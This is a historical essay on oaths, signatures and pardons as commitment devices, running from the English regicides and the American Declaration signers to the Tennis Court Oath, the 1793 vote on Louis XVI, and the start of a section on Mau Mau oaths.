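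The new king needed to forgive many people. Polsom-Jenkins (2015) points out in *The Act of Oblivion* that Charles could not have returned without the help of former enemies in the army, above all Monck, and could not risk driving them back into rebellion. Parliament's *An Act of Free and Generall Pardon Indempnity and Oblivion* (1660) pardoned treason, murder and other crimes that people had committed under the authority of either side since January 1638, the month before the Scots signed their covenant. Judges had to interpret the Act in the subject's favour. An official who harassed a pardoned person owed that person triple damages, plus ten pounds to the Crown. These provisions would have reassured a former rebel who doubted the king's word, since the rebel could take the king's officers to court.

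Parliament excluded those responsible for the king's death from the pardon. It listed 49 people by name, most of them signers or other judges, and two men described only by the masks they had worn on the scaffold. Parliament did not know who the masked men were, but the signers had left their names on the death warrant. UK Parliament's *Death Warrant of King Charles I* records that the authorities used the document to identify the signers for prosecution, and that the House of Lords recovered it on 31 July 1660 from a man in the Tower.

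Of the 59 signers, 38 were still alive, and the Crown executed nine of them. It executed 13 people in all over the king's death, but four had not signed: the prosecutor John Cook, the preacher Hugh Peters, and the army officers Francis Hacker and Daniel Axtell. The Novium, a museum in Chichester, counts all 13 as signers, and Barclay also gives 13 executions. The Novium says that another 16 signers went to prison for life, one received a pardon and many fled. Parliament's *An Act for the Attainder of severall persons* records the first ten executions. The other three men, all signers, had escaped to the Continent, but an English envoy had them seized in Holland, and they were executed in 1662.

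That leaves about a dozen. John Hutchinson kept his life and lost only the right to hold office. Nearly all the others went abroad, including William Cawley, a former member of Parliament for Chichester, who died in Switzerland in 1667. The royalists even dug up Cromwell's body and hanged it.

In June 1660 an ambiguous proclamation calling on the regicides to surrender led nineteen of the excepted men to give themselves up. They then argued that its wording, which the Act describes as "some conceived doubtfull words", entitled them to mercy. Parliament compromised by allowing courts to condemn them but forbidding their execution unless it passed a further Act. Most spent the rest of their lives as prisoners.

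In the numerical model, people who had burned their bridges could still escape by fleeing abroad, and many of the regicides did so. But the regicides never all had the same chance of being forgiven. Ingoldsby had valuable services to offer the royalists, and a story that let them forgive him without seeming to excuse the king's death.

The others could not save the republic, because the pardon had removed most people's reason to fight beside them. A soldier who had fought Charles I for years now had little to fear from his son. The Act also protected the lives and property of eighteen leading figures who had no hand in the execution, including Cromwell's son-in-law Charles Fleetwood, provided they never again accepted public office in England.

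### An oath against an oath

The republic had also tried to bind people who had never touched the death warrant. It had abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords, and many of its subjects still felt bound by the covenant they had sworn in 1643 or 1644. In October 1649 Parliament called for signatures to a new promise, known as the Engagement, and asked for the names of anyone who refused. (Historians also use "the Engagement" for the Scottish nobles' deal with Charles I in 1647, which was a different thing.)

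On 2 January 1650 Parliament extended the requirement to every man aged eighteen or over. *An Act For Subscribing the Engagement* required them to promise to be "true and faithful" to the Commonwealth as it then stood, without a king or House of Lords. An office-holder who did not sign by 20 February lost his post. If he kept taking its profits, he forfeited double their value, and half of that went to the person who had informed on him.

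Everyone else who refused to sign the Engagement faced a subtler penalty, the loss of the right to sue. Suppose a farmer who had not signed had lent his neighbour £20. If he sued for the money on or after 20 April, the neighbour could point out that he had not signed, and the court had to stop the case until he did. The government did not need to hunt for refusers, because debtors had a motive to expose them.

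The Engagement worked as a counter-oath, though it never mentioned the covenant. Someone who had sworn to defend the king's person and authority now had to promise loyalty to the regime that had killed him and abolished his office. Pamphleteers argued for months over whether an honest man could do this. Edward Vallance's *Oaths, Casuistry, and Equivocation* (2001) argues that the controversy was mainly about how an oath binds, whereas earlier historians had focused on the duty to obey whoever holds power.

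The government's defenders argued that covenants were conditional on circumstances. *The Bounds & Bonds of Public Obedience* (1649), a tract attributed to Anthony Ascham, maintained that every promise under oath carries conditions. It argued that the Scots had already broken the covenant, that the government the covenant assumed no longer existed, and that even a sacred covenant could expire. *The Grand Case of Conscience Concerning the Engagement Stated & Resolved* (1650) quoted the Roman philosopher Seneca on its title page as saying that a man breaks his word only if everything is still as it was when he gave it, and that any change leaves him free to decide again. Hardly any promise would be binding under that rule, because something always changes.

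Opponents replied that such an oath could not be dissolved and did not depend on what the other side did. *A Pack of Old Puritans* (1650), whose imprint names its printers as "the Company of Covenant-Keepers", attacked John Dury, a minister who had recommended signing. It quoted his own statement that nobody should press a duty on another's conscience without clearly showing that the duty was right.

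According to Vallance's article, Anglican royalists advised readers in print not to sign, but permitted signing in two private manuscripts written for people who had asked their advice. An adviser could sincerely think both that refusal was best for the cause and that a particular correspondent, who stood to lose his living, had a good enough excuse. But a coalition can dissolve through such exceptions while its public position stays firm, and its members may not notice until they need one another.

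The republic's rulers did not get much from the Engagement either. Cromwell, by then Lord Protector, repealed it in January 1654. *An Ordinance for repealing of several Acts and Resolves of Parliament*, issued by Cromwell and his Council, conceded that such oaths had proved "burthens and snares to tender Consciences" and restored non-signers' right to sue. Six years later England had a king and a House of Lords again, and few of those who had signed fought to prevent it. A promise taken from people under threat of losing their jobs seems to have helped the republic as little as the covenant had helped Charles I.

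### What the American delegates signed

The American colonists had been fighting British troops for more than a year when their delegates to the Second Continental Congress in Philadelphia renounced George III in July 1776. For a British subject this was treason. *Why Did the Signers of the Declaration Engage in this Treasonous Act?* (Simner, 2021) quotes the historian Pauline Maier, who wrote that the Declaration of Independence was, to its opponents, "nothing less than a public confession of treason". The penalty, which the English regicides had suffered, was to be hanged, cut down alive, disembowelled, beheaded and quartered.

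The Declaration ended with a mutual oath, or something close to one. In the text reproduced in Colonial Williamsburg's *The Signers*, the delegates rely on divine Providence and "mutually pledge to each other our Lives, our Fortunes and our sacred Honor". The pledge set no penalty and did not say what would count as breaking it. The king could already take a rebel's life and property, and could give them back with a pardon. The pledge added honour, which the king could not restore among colleagues the rebel had abandoned. In the terms of the earlier model, a defector would lose something that a pardon could not return, although the loss would be small for anyone who did not care what the others thought.

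It is less clear why the delegates signed at all. Maier noted that only a clerk had signed the English Declaration of Rights of 1689, and that the people who wrote comparable documents elsewhere in Europe did not sign them. She suggested that the Americans wanted to show that prominent men from every colony supported the text, since the British dismissed Congress as a faction. Simner thinks the many lawyers among the delegates were preparing a legal document for peace negotiations, and such a document would have needed signatures. Either explanation could be true even if no delegate was thinking about defection.

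### When the bridge burned

Americans celebrate 4 July, but the delegates exposed themselves in stages over more than six months:

| Date | What happened | Whose part became public |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 1776 | Twelve colonies voted for independence and one abstained | No individual's |
| 4 July | Congress approved the text, and a printer made about 200 copies | John Hancock, the president, and Charles Thomson, the secretary |
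| 2 August | Most delegates signed a single parchment copy | Nobody else's |
| Later in 1776 | Several more signed | Nobody else's |
| 18 January 1777 | Congress authorised a printing with the signers' names | Every signer's except Thomas McKean's |

McKean signed last, some time after the January printing. American Heritage's *The Delegates Behind the Declaration* (2026) mentions evidence that he may have signed as late as 1781.

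The colonies had not hidden whom they sent to Congress, so the British could already treat all the delegates as rebels. But until January, the British had no proof of who had endorsed independence. The parchment travelled with Congress, and Simner argues that the delegates would probably have destroyed it if they had been about to lose. So from August to January, the delegates could use the signatures as leverage over one another while keeping the evidence from the king.

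The delegates published the signers' names after George Washington's victories at Trenton on 26 December and Princeton on 3 January. Maier did not think the timing was an accident. She wrote that the signers were not "given to throwing their fate into God's hands needlessly". Schelling's ideal was to bind oneself conspicuously and irreversibly, but the delegates waited to do so until they had more reason to think they might win. By then they had come through the worst stretch of the war so far, when a public commitment might have steadied their supporters most.

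This also undermines the story that Hancock wrote his name large so that "John Bull", meaning the English, could read it without spectacles. American Heritage notes that people were telling the story years afterwards. Printed copies had already carried his name for a month when he signed the parchment, which no Englishman was likely to see.

The most famous remark about the signing is just as doubtful. Benjamin Franklin is said to have warned that they must all hang together or they would all hang separately. Colonial Williamsburg states this as fact, while American Heritage says only that it was reported. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *They Signed Away Their Lives for You* (1947), it was a standing joke in Congress long before Franklin supposedly made it. The joke makes sense only if the British would hang a delegate who had left the others as readily as one who had stayed, but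 before the end of the year British commanders offered to spare those who left.

### The pardon of November 1776

On 30 November 1776, as Washington's army retreated across New Jersey, General William Howe and his brother Richard, an admiral, offered a pardon to any American who came forward within sixty days and promised to "remain in peaceful obedience to his Majesty". Those who accepted swore allegiance to George III and received "protection papers". Simner reports that within a few weeks British officials had counted more than three thousand people who had accepted.

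Their timing fits the earlier model well. The rebels appeared to be losing, the British army was close enough to protect or punish people, and nobody could be sure how long the terms would last. Most of those who accepted had probably never signed anything for Congress, so they gave up little honour. The victories at Trenton and Princeton then changed what they could expect from each side.

Simner uses the offer to argue that the signers took very little risk. He says they knew, when they let Congress publish their names, that they could escape a treason charge by swearing the same oath. This overstates their safety, because the sixty days ended on 29 January 1777, eleven days after Congress authorised the printing, and a British government that won the war later would have had no obligation to repeat the offer. A delegate would have been foolish to count on another pardon, though he could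 reasonably hope for one, since British commanders were inclined to offer them and Richard Howe had already made a similar offer in June 1776.

### Richard Stockton

One signer, Richard Stockton, a rich lawyer from Princeton, New Jersey, may have accepted. Simner says that the British arrested him on 3 November 1776, and that he initialed the required statement on 29 December and went free. American Heritage says that they captured him in December, after loyalists revealed where he was staying, and that he stayed in prison until Congress arranged an exchange. It also says that there was not "a single defection" among the 56 signers.

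The *Post*'s article says that Stockton did sign, after his captors marched him through snow, locked him in an unheated cell and left him without food for a day. It calls this the nearest any signer came to turning traitor. He returned home an invalid and died in 1781.

He probably signed. The *Post* wanted to honour the signers and had good reason to leave the episode out, so its admission is some evidence that he did. Congress may have been negotiating for his exchange at the same time. If he did sign, he defected, but he had been in British hands for weeks and promised only to stop resisting. We can therefore learn little from his case about whether the pledge could bind a man who was free to choose. New Jersey's four other signers were still free and did not take the pardon.

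### What the signers suffered

According to popular legend, the British hunted down the signers and ruined them for signing. The *Post*'s article, for example, says that they were "hunted, shot, captured, robbed" and that the British singled them out, but it also says that the British hanged none of them and that most died in their beds.

The dates don't fit the legend that signers suffered because they signed. British troops wrecked Francis Lewis's Long Island house within weeks of his signing in August 1776, before Congress had published his name. They later imprisoned his wife, who died not long after her release. The soldiers may have known Lewis as a member of Congress, or simply as a rich rebel in their path, but they could hardly have known he was a signer. Stockton's capture also came before the names were published, and Josiah Bartlett of New Hampshire lost his house to arson before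 he signed the Declaration.

Four more signers became prisoners later, when everyone knew who had signed, and the British treated them as captured officers. George Walton of Georgia was commanding a regiment at Savannah when they shot him off his horse. They demanded a brigadier general in exchange for him and eventually accepted a navy captain. They captured Thomas Heyward, Arthur Middleton and Edward Rutledge of South Carolina at Charleston in 1780 and exchanged them the following year. The British could have tried all four for treason. They may have hesitated because the Americans held British prisoners too, but they evidently did not consider signing the Declaration unforgivable, whereas Charles II had thought that of most of the signatures on his father's death warrant.

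*American Heritage* counts nine signers who died during the war, six of them as a direct or indirect result of it. Some of these cases are generous, since Button Gwinnett of Georgia died after a duel with an American general, and Thomas Lynch was lost at sea when he was already ill with a fever he had caught on recruiting duty before he signed. *American Heritage* also counts 17 signers who suffered severe property losses, while the *Post* says at least 14 lost homes or belongings. These hardships were real, but many of their neighbours who never signed anything suffered them too. The signers who outlived the war reached an average age of 69.

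### Did the signature hold them?

Only one of the 56 signers is known to have submitted to the British, and he was in prison at the time. This is weaker evidence for the power of a signature than it would be if the signers had been chosen at random, because the colonies had been replacing waverers. American Heritage notes that several delegates were last-minute substitutes for men who had refused to vote for independence or support it. Pennsylvania elected five of its signers late in July, after the vote, to strengthen a shaky delegation. Sixteen signers had not voted for independence on 2 July, mostly because they were absent, not yet elected, or waiting for instructions from home.

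Suppose 50 of a congress's 60 members would stay loyal whatever happened and the other 10 would desert in a crisis. Before anyone signs, the colonies replace those 10 with loyal men. All 60 members then sign, and none deserts. Signing changed nobody's behaviour, but an observer would credit it for their loyalty.

The non-signers' later conduct fits this explanation. According to the *Post*, some men attended Congress in the first days of July and then quietly disappeared, and a few members went over to the British. Others stayed with the revolution throughout without signing. Washington was with his army in New York when the others signed. John Dickinson of Pennsylvania argued against independence in Congress, refused to sign, and then served with the militia.

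The English death warrant has the same problem. More than half of the judges did not sign it, and those who did were presumably more committed or more compromised already. But the regicides' later conduct is easier to attribute to signing, because the law of 1660 treated them far worse than other rebels. A signer who fled to Switzerland was escaping a danger his signature had created. No American signer faced a comparable difference in treatment from other rebels.

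In America, the best evidence that signing itself kept anyone committed comes from the reluctant signers. John Adams recalled that several men signed "with regret" and others with many doubts. George Read of Delaware voted against independence on 2 July, signed anyway and became an ardent supporter. Robert Morris of Pennsylvania deliberately stayed away from the vote and complained that the Declaration was premature, but he signed it and later used his personal credit to keep the army supplied. Signing gave both men more to lose from a British victory. But they also had careers on the American side and, after January 1777, better reason to expect it to win, so even these cases do not isolate the effect of signing.

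Even if signing bound nobody, it could still have helped the others decide whom to trust. A delegate who refused to sign showed them that he might leave before they had trusted him with anything further. The test is crude, since it would have excluded Dickinson, who stayed loyal to the revolution without signing, and admitted Ingoldsby, who signed and later changed sides.

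## France, 1789–1816: the Tennis Court Oath and the vote to kill the king

In June 1789 several hundred French deputies swore to stay together until France had a constitution, and signed their names, somewhat as the American delegates had done. The oath helped them through one dangerous week. In January 1793 the members of a later assembly, some of them the same men, voted aloud, one by one, on whether the king should die. Those who voted for death did something like what the English regicides had done. The vote made most of them lasting enemies of the royal family, but before the year was out they were sending one another to the guillotine.

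### The locked hall

Louis XVI was close to bankruptcy when he summoned the Estates General, an advisory assembly that had not met since 1614. It consisted of the clergy, the nobles and the Third Estate, which represented everyone else. Each group traditionally cast one vote, so the clergy and nobles could outvote the Third Estate. After six weeks of deadlock, the Third Estate and a few priests declared themselves the National Assembly on 17 June 1789.

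The deputies protected themselves with a threat, which Mathiez (1913) quotes in *Les grandes journées de la Constituante*. They declared all existing taxes illegal because the nation had never consented to them, but authorised people to keep paying until the day the Assembly separated, for whatever reason. If the king dissolved it, nobody would owe him taxes. They also guaranteed the royal debt (Blackman, 2020, *Sovereignty at Stake in 1789*), which gave the crown's creditors a reason to want the Assembly to survive.

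On 19 June the clergy voted by 149 to 135 to join them. The next morning the Assembly's president, the astronomer Jean-Sylvain Bailly, found soldiers guarding the door of its hall. According to the minutes, printed in the Archives parlementaires as *Communes : ouverture de la séance du 20 juin 1789*, an officer told him that workmen were preparing the room for a royal session. Bailly went in to collect his papers and saw that the workmen had removed most of the benches. Jean-Paul Rabaut Saint-Étienne, a deputy whose account Mathiez reprints, thought the preparations were a childish pretext for keeping the clergy from joining.

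The deputies walked to a nearby indoor tennis court, a bare room about thirty metres long, and made a desk for Bailly from a door and two barrels. A sick deputy had himself carried in.

### What they swore

The oath was a compromise. Drawing on deputies' letters and diaries, Blackman reports that the radical priest Emmanuel Sieyès wanted the Assembly to move to Paris, where its supporters could protect it. Two conservatives, Pierre-Victor Malouet and Joseph Martin-Dauch, wanted any decision to depend on the king's approval. Jean-Joseph Mounier, a moderate from Dauphiné, proposed an oath instead, and his motion ended the discussion of Paris. The official minutes record only Mounier's proposal and unanimous applause, which supports Blackman's warning that the *Archives parlementaires* leave out much of what deputies argued about in 1789.

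The oath's wording survives in the minutes, printed with Dreux Brézé's *Communes : seconde lettre de M. le marquis de Brézé*, a letter from the royal master of ceremonies. Each member was to swear "never to separate", and to meet wherever circumstances required, until the kingdom's constitution was established on solid foundations, and then to confirm the oath with his signature. Bailly and the secretaries swore first, followed by the rest. They all shouted "Long live the King!" and signed as a clerk called the roll of districts.

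Martin-Dauch signed too, but wrote "opponent" after his name. *Communes : discussion suite au refus du député Martin d'Auch*, the record of what Camus, Bailly and Martin-Dauch said, describes a general cry of indignation. Bailly asked the others to hear him out. Martin-Dauch said he could not swear to carry out decisions the king had not approved, and Bailly replied that everyone there already accepted that laws needed the king's approval. Martin-Dauch still refused, and the deputies decided to leave his signature on the register as proof that members were free to disagree.

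The usual figure of 576 out of 577 deputies taking the oath seems to count everybody who signed that day, including some who were not yet deputies. The manuscript list transcribed in the Archives parlementaires' *Liste des signataires du Serment du Jeu de Paume* has about 555 names in its main part, including Martin-Dauch's. It then lists 21 substitutes and men whose elections the Assembly had not yet confirmed, for a total of about 576. The Musée de la Révolution française's *Le serment du jeu de paume (1848)* gives 577 as the number present and adds that 57 absentees signed two days later.

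Others stayed out more quietly than Martin-Dauch. The historian Armand Brette, whom Mathiez quotes, found that four deputies of the Third Estate refused to sign and that 12 of the 19 priests who had already joined it abstained. But firm royalists such as Malouet signed. Another signer, Charrier, later led a royalist revolt in the Lozère and was beheaded for it.

### A promise to stay in the room

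The oath set no penalty, but it forbade one act, separating, that anybody could see. An Athenian who had sworn to kill tyrants might have argued for months about whether the democracy had fallen, but a French deputy who went home had clearly broken his oath. His colleagues had heard him swear, and his constituents could read his name. He was also promising only to continue what he was already doing, for a limited time, which made it easier for cautious men to swear.

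The oath was clearer about what it prohibited than about when it ended, because people can disagree about whether a constitution rests on solid foundations. In practice this did little harm. The deputies finished a constitution in September 1791 and went home, although that constitution lasted less than a year.

The deputies also avoided burning their bridges with the king. Isaac Le Chapelier, a radical from Brittany, wanted to tell him that enemies of the country surrounded his throne. Mounier objected that they should save such accusations until they had heard what the king had to say. The deputies bound themselves to one another but left the king an easy way to come over to their side.

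Some people still thought the oath was rebellion. A priest named Coster wrote in his journal that a deputy from Lorraine named Mayer was tormented by having sworn it. When guards came for a pickpocket next to him who had dressed as a deputy of the Third Estate, Mayer thought they were arresting everyone who had taken the oath, and went mad. Coster remained with the clergy who opposed the Assembly, so he may have been glad to repeat the story, but he also says rumours of arrests were widespread.

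### The royal session of 23 June

On 22 June the hall was still shut, so the deputies met in a church. The Archives parlementaires' *Communes : signature du Serment du jeu de Paume* records that members who had missed the oath because of illness or other obstacles took it then. The majority of the clergy arrived the same day.

The next morning, with troops around the hall, Louis XVI annulled the decisions of 17 June and insisted that the three orders remain distinct. He also offered to raise no new taxes without the consent of the nation's representatives, publish annual accounts, and abolish the sealed letters by which the crown imprisoned people without trial. Then he told the deputies "to separate at once" and to meet the following day, each order on its own.

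The king had used the same verb as the oath, so nobody could doubt that the oath applied. The nobles and some of the clergy left, and the rest stayed in their seats, as they had resolved to do at the end of the meeting in the tennis court. The night before the session, about a dozen deputies at the Breton Club, a radical group, had also agreed to tell colleagues what was coming and how to respond. Each man could therefore expect the others to stay, which is what a player in Myerson's game needs to believe before he risks staying himself.

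*Discussion sur le pouvoir des députés*, by Camus, Barnave and colleagues, records the debate that followed. The comte de Mirabeau, a nobleman elected by the Third Estate, admitted that the king's proposals might have saved the country if gifts from a despot were not always dangerous. He told the deputies that their oath did not allow them to separate before they had made a constitution. When the master of ceremonies repeated the king's order, Mirabeau answered that they would leave only at the point of the bayonet. "We have sworn it," Sieyès said, "and our oath will not be in vain." The deputies voted unanimously to stand by their earlier decisions.

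Mirabeau then proposed that the deputies declare themselves inviolable, and the motion passed by 493 votes to 34. Anyone who, during or after the session, prosecuted or arrested a deputy for what he had said in the Assembly would be a traitor guilty of a capital crime, as would anyone who helped, whoever had given the order. Only a victorious Assembly could carry out this threat, but it was aimed at the officers and judges the king would need, and an officer told to arrest Mirabeau now had to consider who would be governing France in a year.

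### Why the king gave way

On 24 June most of the clergy disobeyed the king and returned to the Assembly. Forty-seven nobles followed on the 25th, led by the king's cousin, the duke of Orléans. On the 27th Louis XVI told the remaining nobles and clergy to join them.

EBSCO's *Oath of the Tennis Court* says the oath forced the king to accept a national assembly. Mathiez gives other reasons: the support of sympathetic nobles, the popular finance minister's offer to resign, investors' fear that the state would default, crowds in the streets, and disobedience in the army.

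There is strong evidence that the king faced unrest in Paris and unreliable troops. Jacques Necker, the finance minister, told him that Paris was ready to rise and that its financial offices had closed. Soldiers of the French Guards left their barracks on 25 June and went drinking round Paris, cheering the Third Estate. The Saxon envoy reported that the king's own bodyguards refused to patrol against the crowds, and that some Swiss troops had told the people lodging them that they would disable their muskets if ordered to march.

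In a more dramatic story, two or three squadrons of bodyguards advanced to cut the deputies down on 23 June, until a handful of nobles, including Lafayette, blocked their path with drawn swords. The story comes from the memoirs of a deputy who had heard it from one of the nobles, so it deserves some caution.

None of this would have helped the deputies much if they had gone home, because soldiers can refuse to fire on an assembly only while it is sitting. The oath probably helped most by keeping the deputies together while the king found out how few troops he could rely on. This is hard to prove, since the deputies had already defied him on 17 June and had a plan for the 23rd. A plain agreement to stay seated, without an oath, might have been enough to keep them together.

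The king also backed down partly to gain time. Mathiez says that the king began calling 20,000 troops to positions around Paris and Versailles on 26 June, the day before he gave in. He dismissed Necker on 11 July, and three days later the Parisians stormed the Bastille. The deputies' promise to stay together would have been a poor defence against those troops.

### The signers become enemies

Mounier was among the first to leave. In October 1789 a crowd marched from Paris to Versailles and brought the royal family back to the capital, and the Assembly followed. Mounier had proposed the oath partly to keep the Assembly from moving to Paris. He went home to Dauphiné, published a defence of his conduct, and emigrated the next year. France still had no constitution, so by the words of his oath he had left too soon. He could have argued that an assembly surrounded by an armed crowd was no longer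 the one he had promised to stay with. Defenders of the English Engagement had used much the same argument to release people from the covenant.

Mirabeau defected while keeping his seat in the Assembly. He became a paid secret adviser to the court, as the University of Oregon's *Tennis Court Oath (Annotated)* recounts, and his colleagues learned of it only after he died in 1791. The oath could not have stopped him, since it required him only to remain in the Assembly. It also left open what the constitution should say, so royalists and radicals could swear it together and then fight over the text.

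On the first anniversary of the oath, its admirers carried a bronze tablet of the text to the tennis court and held a banquet for three hundred on the way back. Georges Danton proposed the first toast. Robespierre and Antoine Barnave, who had both signed the oath, also gave toasts, and the guests applauded the journalist Camille Desmoulins. All four men had been guillotined by the end of July 1794, and Robespierre had supported the executions of Danton and Desmoulins. Bailly, who had read out the oath, was guillotined in 1793. The painter Jacques-Louis David began a huge canvas of the scene in the tennis court, but some of its heroes became embarrassing and he never finished it.

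### The oath of the clergy

In July 1790 the Assembly turned priests into salaried officials elected by local voters. That November it ordered them to swear loyalty to the nation, the law and the king, and to uphold the constitution, which now included this reform. Each priest had to swear on a Sunday, in church, in front of his parishioners and the town's officials. A priest who refused would lose his post.

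The historian Timothy Tackett made the standard count in *Religion, Revolution, and Regional Culture in Eighteenth-Century France* (1986). Between 52 and 55 per cent of the parish clergy swore, but only seven bishops did. Rates varied greatly by region. More than nine in ten swore in the Var, on the Mediterranean coast, but fewer than one in ten did in Bas-Rhin, on the German border.

Theology alone can hardly explain this regional pattern, since priests everywhere faced the same question. Tackett argues that they were responding largely to the people around them. Priests tended to refuse the oath where clergy were numerous and saw themselves as a separate body under their bishops, as in much of the west. Those who worked more or less alone and thought of themselves as useful citizens were more likely to swear it. Parishioners also pressed their priests one way or the other, and in places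 with many Protestants, Catholics were inclined to see the reform as an attack on their religion. In Tackett's view, this pressure made the oath a kind of referendum on the Revolution.

The deputies in the tennis court had chosen their own oath, and it did not conflict with anything most of them already believed. The clergy had to take theirs or lose their posts, and many thought it contradicted their duty to the pope. After he condemned the reform in the spring of 1791, some who had sworn withdrew their oaths.

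Swearing in public made matters worse. The Assembly wanted to display the nation's unity, but the oath showed every village which side its priest was on. Priests who refused could see that nearly half the others had refused too. Opponents of the Revolution had been scattered and unsure of one another, and the oath gave them common knowledge of their numbers. When the west rose against the republic in 1793, the rebels fought partly for the priests who had refused.

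### The vote on Louis XVI

In August 1792, with France at war and losing, insurgents overthrew the monarchy. A new assembly, the Convention, proclaimed a republic and put Louis XVI on trial. Its members voted one at a time, aloud, in front of a public gallery. Jean-Paul Marat, a radical journalist and deputy, had pressed for an open vote so that the public would know who the traitors were. Critias had used an open ballot in Athens to spread guilt among the voters, and Marat expected this one to expose deputies who were reluctant to share the guilt.

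Printed totals vary, because the clerks made mistakes. Belhomme (1893), in *Les Régicides*, recounted the names for the first two votes, and the totals for the other two are the ones historians usually give:

| Date in January 1793 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Is Louis guilty of conspiring against liberty and the state? | 691 yes, none no |
| 15 | Should the people ratify the judgment? | 287 yes, 424 no |
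| 16–17 | What should the penalty be? | 387 for death, 334 for another penalty or for death on conditions |
| 19 | Should there be a delay? | 310 yes, 380 no |

Of the 387 deputies who voted for death, 26 had asked the Convention to discuss a delay. The other 361 were the smallest possible majority of the 721 deputies who voted, which is why people still say Louis XVI died by a single vote.

Some deputies tried to limit their part in the king's condemnation. On the question of guilt, Belhomme counts 27 whose answers the Convention's officers threw out, mostly because the deputies would not act as judges. Several said they were answering "yes" only as legislators. Many of them had a serious legal objection, since the Convention was acting as accuser, jury and court, but the answer was also convenient for a deputy who thought the monarchy might return. Belhomme writes that many of the Girondins,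 a looser and more moderate group than their Paris-based rivals, the Montagnards, wanted to save Louis without compromising themselves. Sending the judgment to the people for approval would have allowed this. Deputies who voted against sending it had their own reasons, especially the fear of civil war.

Stopping short of calling for the king's death did not always protect people from royalist punishment later. Bishop Henri Grégoire was away on a mission with three colleagues when they drafted a letter in favour of condemning Louis "to death". He refused to sign until they removed those two words. In 1819, under the restored monarchy, the Chamber of Deputies still expelled him as unworthy. The royalists decided what they would not forgive, and they were free to ignore the distinction he had made.

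Those who voted for death understood that they could not turn back. One of them, Robespierre's friend Philippe Le Bas, wrote to his father at the time of the execution that the roads were broken behind them and that they would have to go forward whether they liked it or not. The blogger montagnarde1793 has translated his letters.

### Bound against the king, but not to one another

The vote did not keep the deputies from turning on each other. Belhomme names five who were away for the first votes and came back in time to vote for death without conditions. Marc-David Lasource was guillotined with the Girondin leaders in October 1793, and Danton and Jean-François Delacroix were guillotined in April 1794. Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois helped bring down Robespierre that summer, and the Convention then deported him to Guiana, where he died. Goupilleau de Fontenay was the only one of the five whom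 his colleagues did not execute or deport.

Le Bas asked to be arrested with Robespierre and shot himself. Louis Louchet had proposed the motion to arrest Robespierre. According to the Amis de Robespierre, a society devoted to Robespierre's memory, Louchet had voted for the king's death with conviction and had agreed with Robespierre about the king's trial.

A member who has burned his bridges needs the opponent to lose. That gives him no reason to spare a colleague who seems to be making the opponent's defeat less likely, and it can give him a reason to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deputy would lose 100 if the royal family returned, because it would never forgive him. He puts the chance of this at 30% if a rival faction shares power and 20% if his own side destroys that faction. Destroying it is then worth 10 to him, so he does it if the risk and guilt amount to a loss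 of 5. If he could expect a pardon, so that he would lose only 20 in a restoration, the purge would be worth 2 and he would leave his rivals alone. A group can therefore become more dangerous to its own members when defeat would be disastrous for all of them.

Because the vote was open and not unanimous, it also gave each side a list of deputies to suspect. In the spring of 1793 the Jacobins, the radical club to which many Montagnards belonged, demanded the removal of deputies who had voted to consult the people, including men who had then voted for death. Almost all the deputies who joined the Girondin revolt that summer had voted to consult the people. The vote had probably identified the less reliable members, but some men probably also revolted because their colleagues had branded them as traitors.

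The deputies could also have bound themselves to one another. Their predecessors had declared deputies inviolable in June 1789 to protect them from the king's officers, and the rule also protected deputies from one another. The Convention gave it up on 1 April 1793, frightened because General Charles Dumouriez was going over to the Austrians. From then on it could arrest any member strongly suspected of helping the enemy. The Girondins were the first to use this power, putting Marat on trial, but he was acquitted. Less than six weeks later, an armed crowd surrounded the Convention and made it arrest the Girondin leaders.

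### The law of 1816

The vote was much better at keeping the men who had supported it opposed to the Bourbons. In 1795 Louis XVI's brother, the exiled claimant to the throne, promised mercy to most of his subjects but not to the men who had condemned the king. That autumn the republic chose five Directors to govern it. All five had supported Louis XVI's death, although one of them, Jean-François Reubell, had done so in a letter that the Convention did not count. Two years later three of the Directors drove out a fourth, Lazare Carnot, but none of those three wanted a Bourbon king. When Napoleon had a Bourbon prince, the duke of Enghien, shot in 1804, many people took it as his own pledge to the regicides that he would never restore the family to the throne.

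The bond was not perfect. Paul Barras, another of the Directors, was in contact with royalist agents by 1799 and received a written promise of pardon from the claimant. He later said he had only been leading them on.

The claimant became king in 1814, as Louis XVIII. His constitution forbade any inquiry into opinions and votes from before his return. This offered the regicides the way back that their vote had supposedly made impossible. He also gave seats in the upper house to Jean-Denis Lanjuinais and François-Antoine Boissy d'Anglas, who had both signed the Tennis Court Oath and later voted to spare his brother. The constitution had been in force for less than a year when Napoleon escaped from Elba, and many of the regicides went back to him. Some may have distrusted the king's promise, but others had careers with Napoleon to resume.

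After Waterloo the king's ministers proposed an amnesty that would have left the regicides alone. The Chamber of Deputies, which was more royalist than the king, insisted on an exception. The law of 12 January 1816 banished for life those who had voted for Louis XVI's death and had later supported Napoleon's return or taken a post under him. They had a month to leave the country. The vote alone was not enough for banishment, so Barras, who had not supported Napoleon in 1815, died in France. But the king's promise gave the regicides little protection once his own supporters wanted revenge.

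Roughly 150 men went into exile. Joseph Fouché was among them, though he had done more for Louis XVIII than Ingoldsby had done for Charles II. He had eased the king's return to Paris in 1815 and served him as minister of police, a post he had just held under Napoleon. David died in Brussels. Sieyès, who had told the deputies in 1789 that their oath would not be in vain, came back in 1830 at 82, after another revolution had driven out the Bourbons. The new king, Louis-Philippe, was the son of the duke of Orléans, who had led the nobles into the Assembly in 1789, voted for the death of his cousin Louis XVI, and been guillotined ten months later.

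## Forced oaths and forced crimes in the twentieth century

In the early 1950s, the Mau Mau movement in central Kenya rose up against British colonial rule. Its supporters were mainly Kikuyu, along with the neighbouring Embu and Meru. The movement swore in much of the population, often by force, and people who refused the oath could be killed, whereas French priests who refused the oath of 1790 lost their posts. Yet many who had sworn were soon fighting on the British side. Later in the century, rebel armies in Uganda and Sierra Leone kidnapped recruits and made some of them commit crimes against their own communities, so that they would think they could never go home.

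### The oath of unity

Mau Mau began among Kikuyu tenants on white settlers' farms. *Who Deserves to Die?* (Mbunga, 2025) describes how the settlers tripled the tenants' labour obligations to 270 days a year and reduced their herds and plots. Between 1946 and 1952 the authorities evicted more than 100,000 of them. The overcrowded Kikuyu reserves had little land for them, and without land a man could not afford to marry or gain the standing of a full adult. Mau Mau promised *ithaka na wĩathi*, roughly "land and self-mastery". The government banned the movement in 1950 and declared a state of emergency in October 1952.

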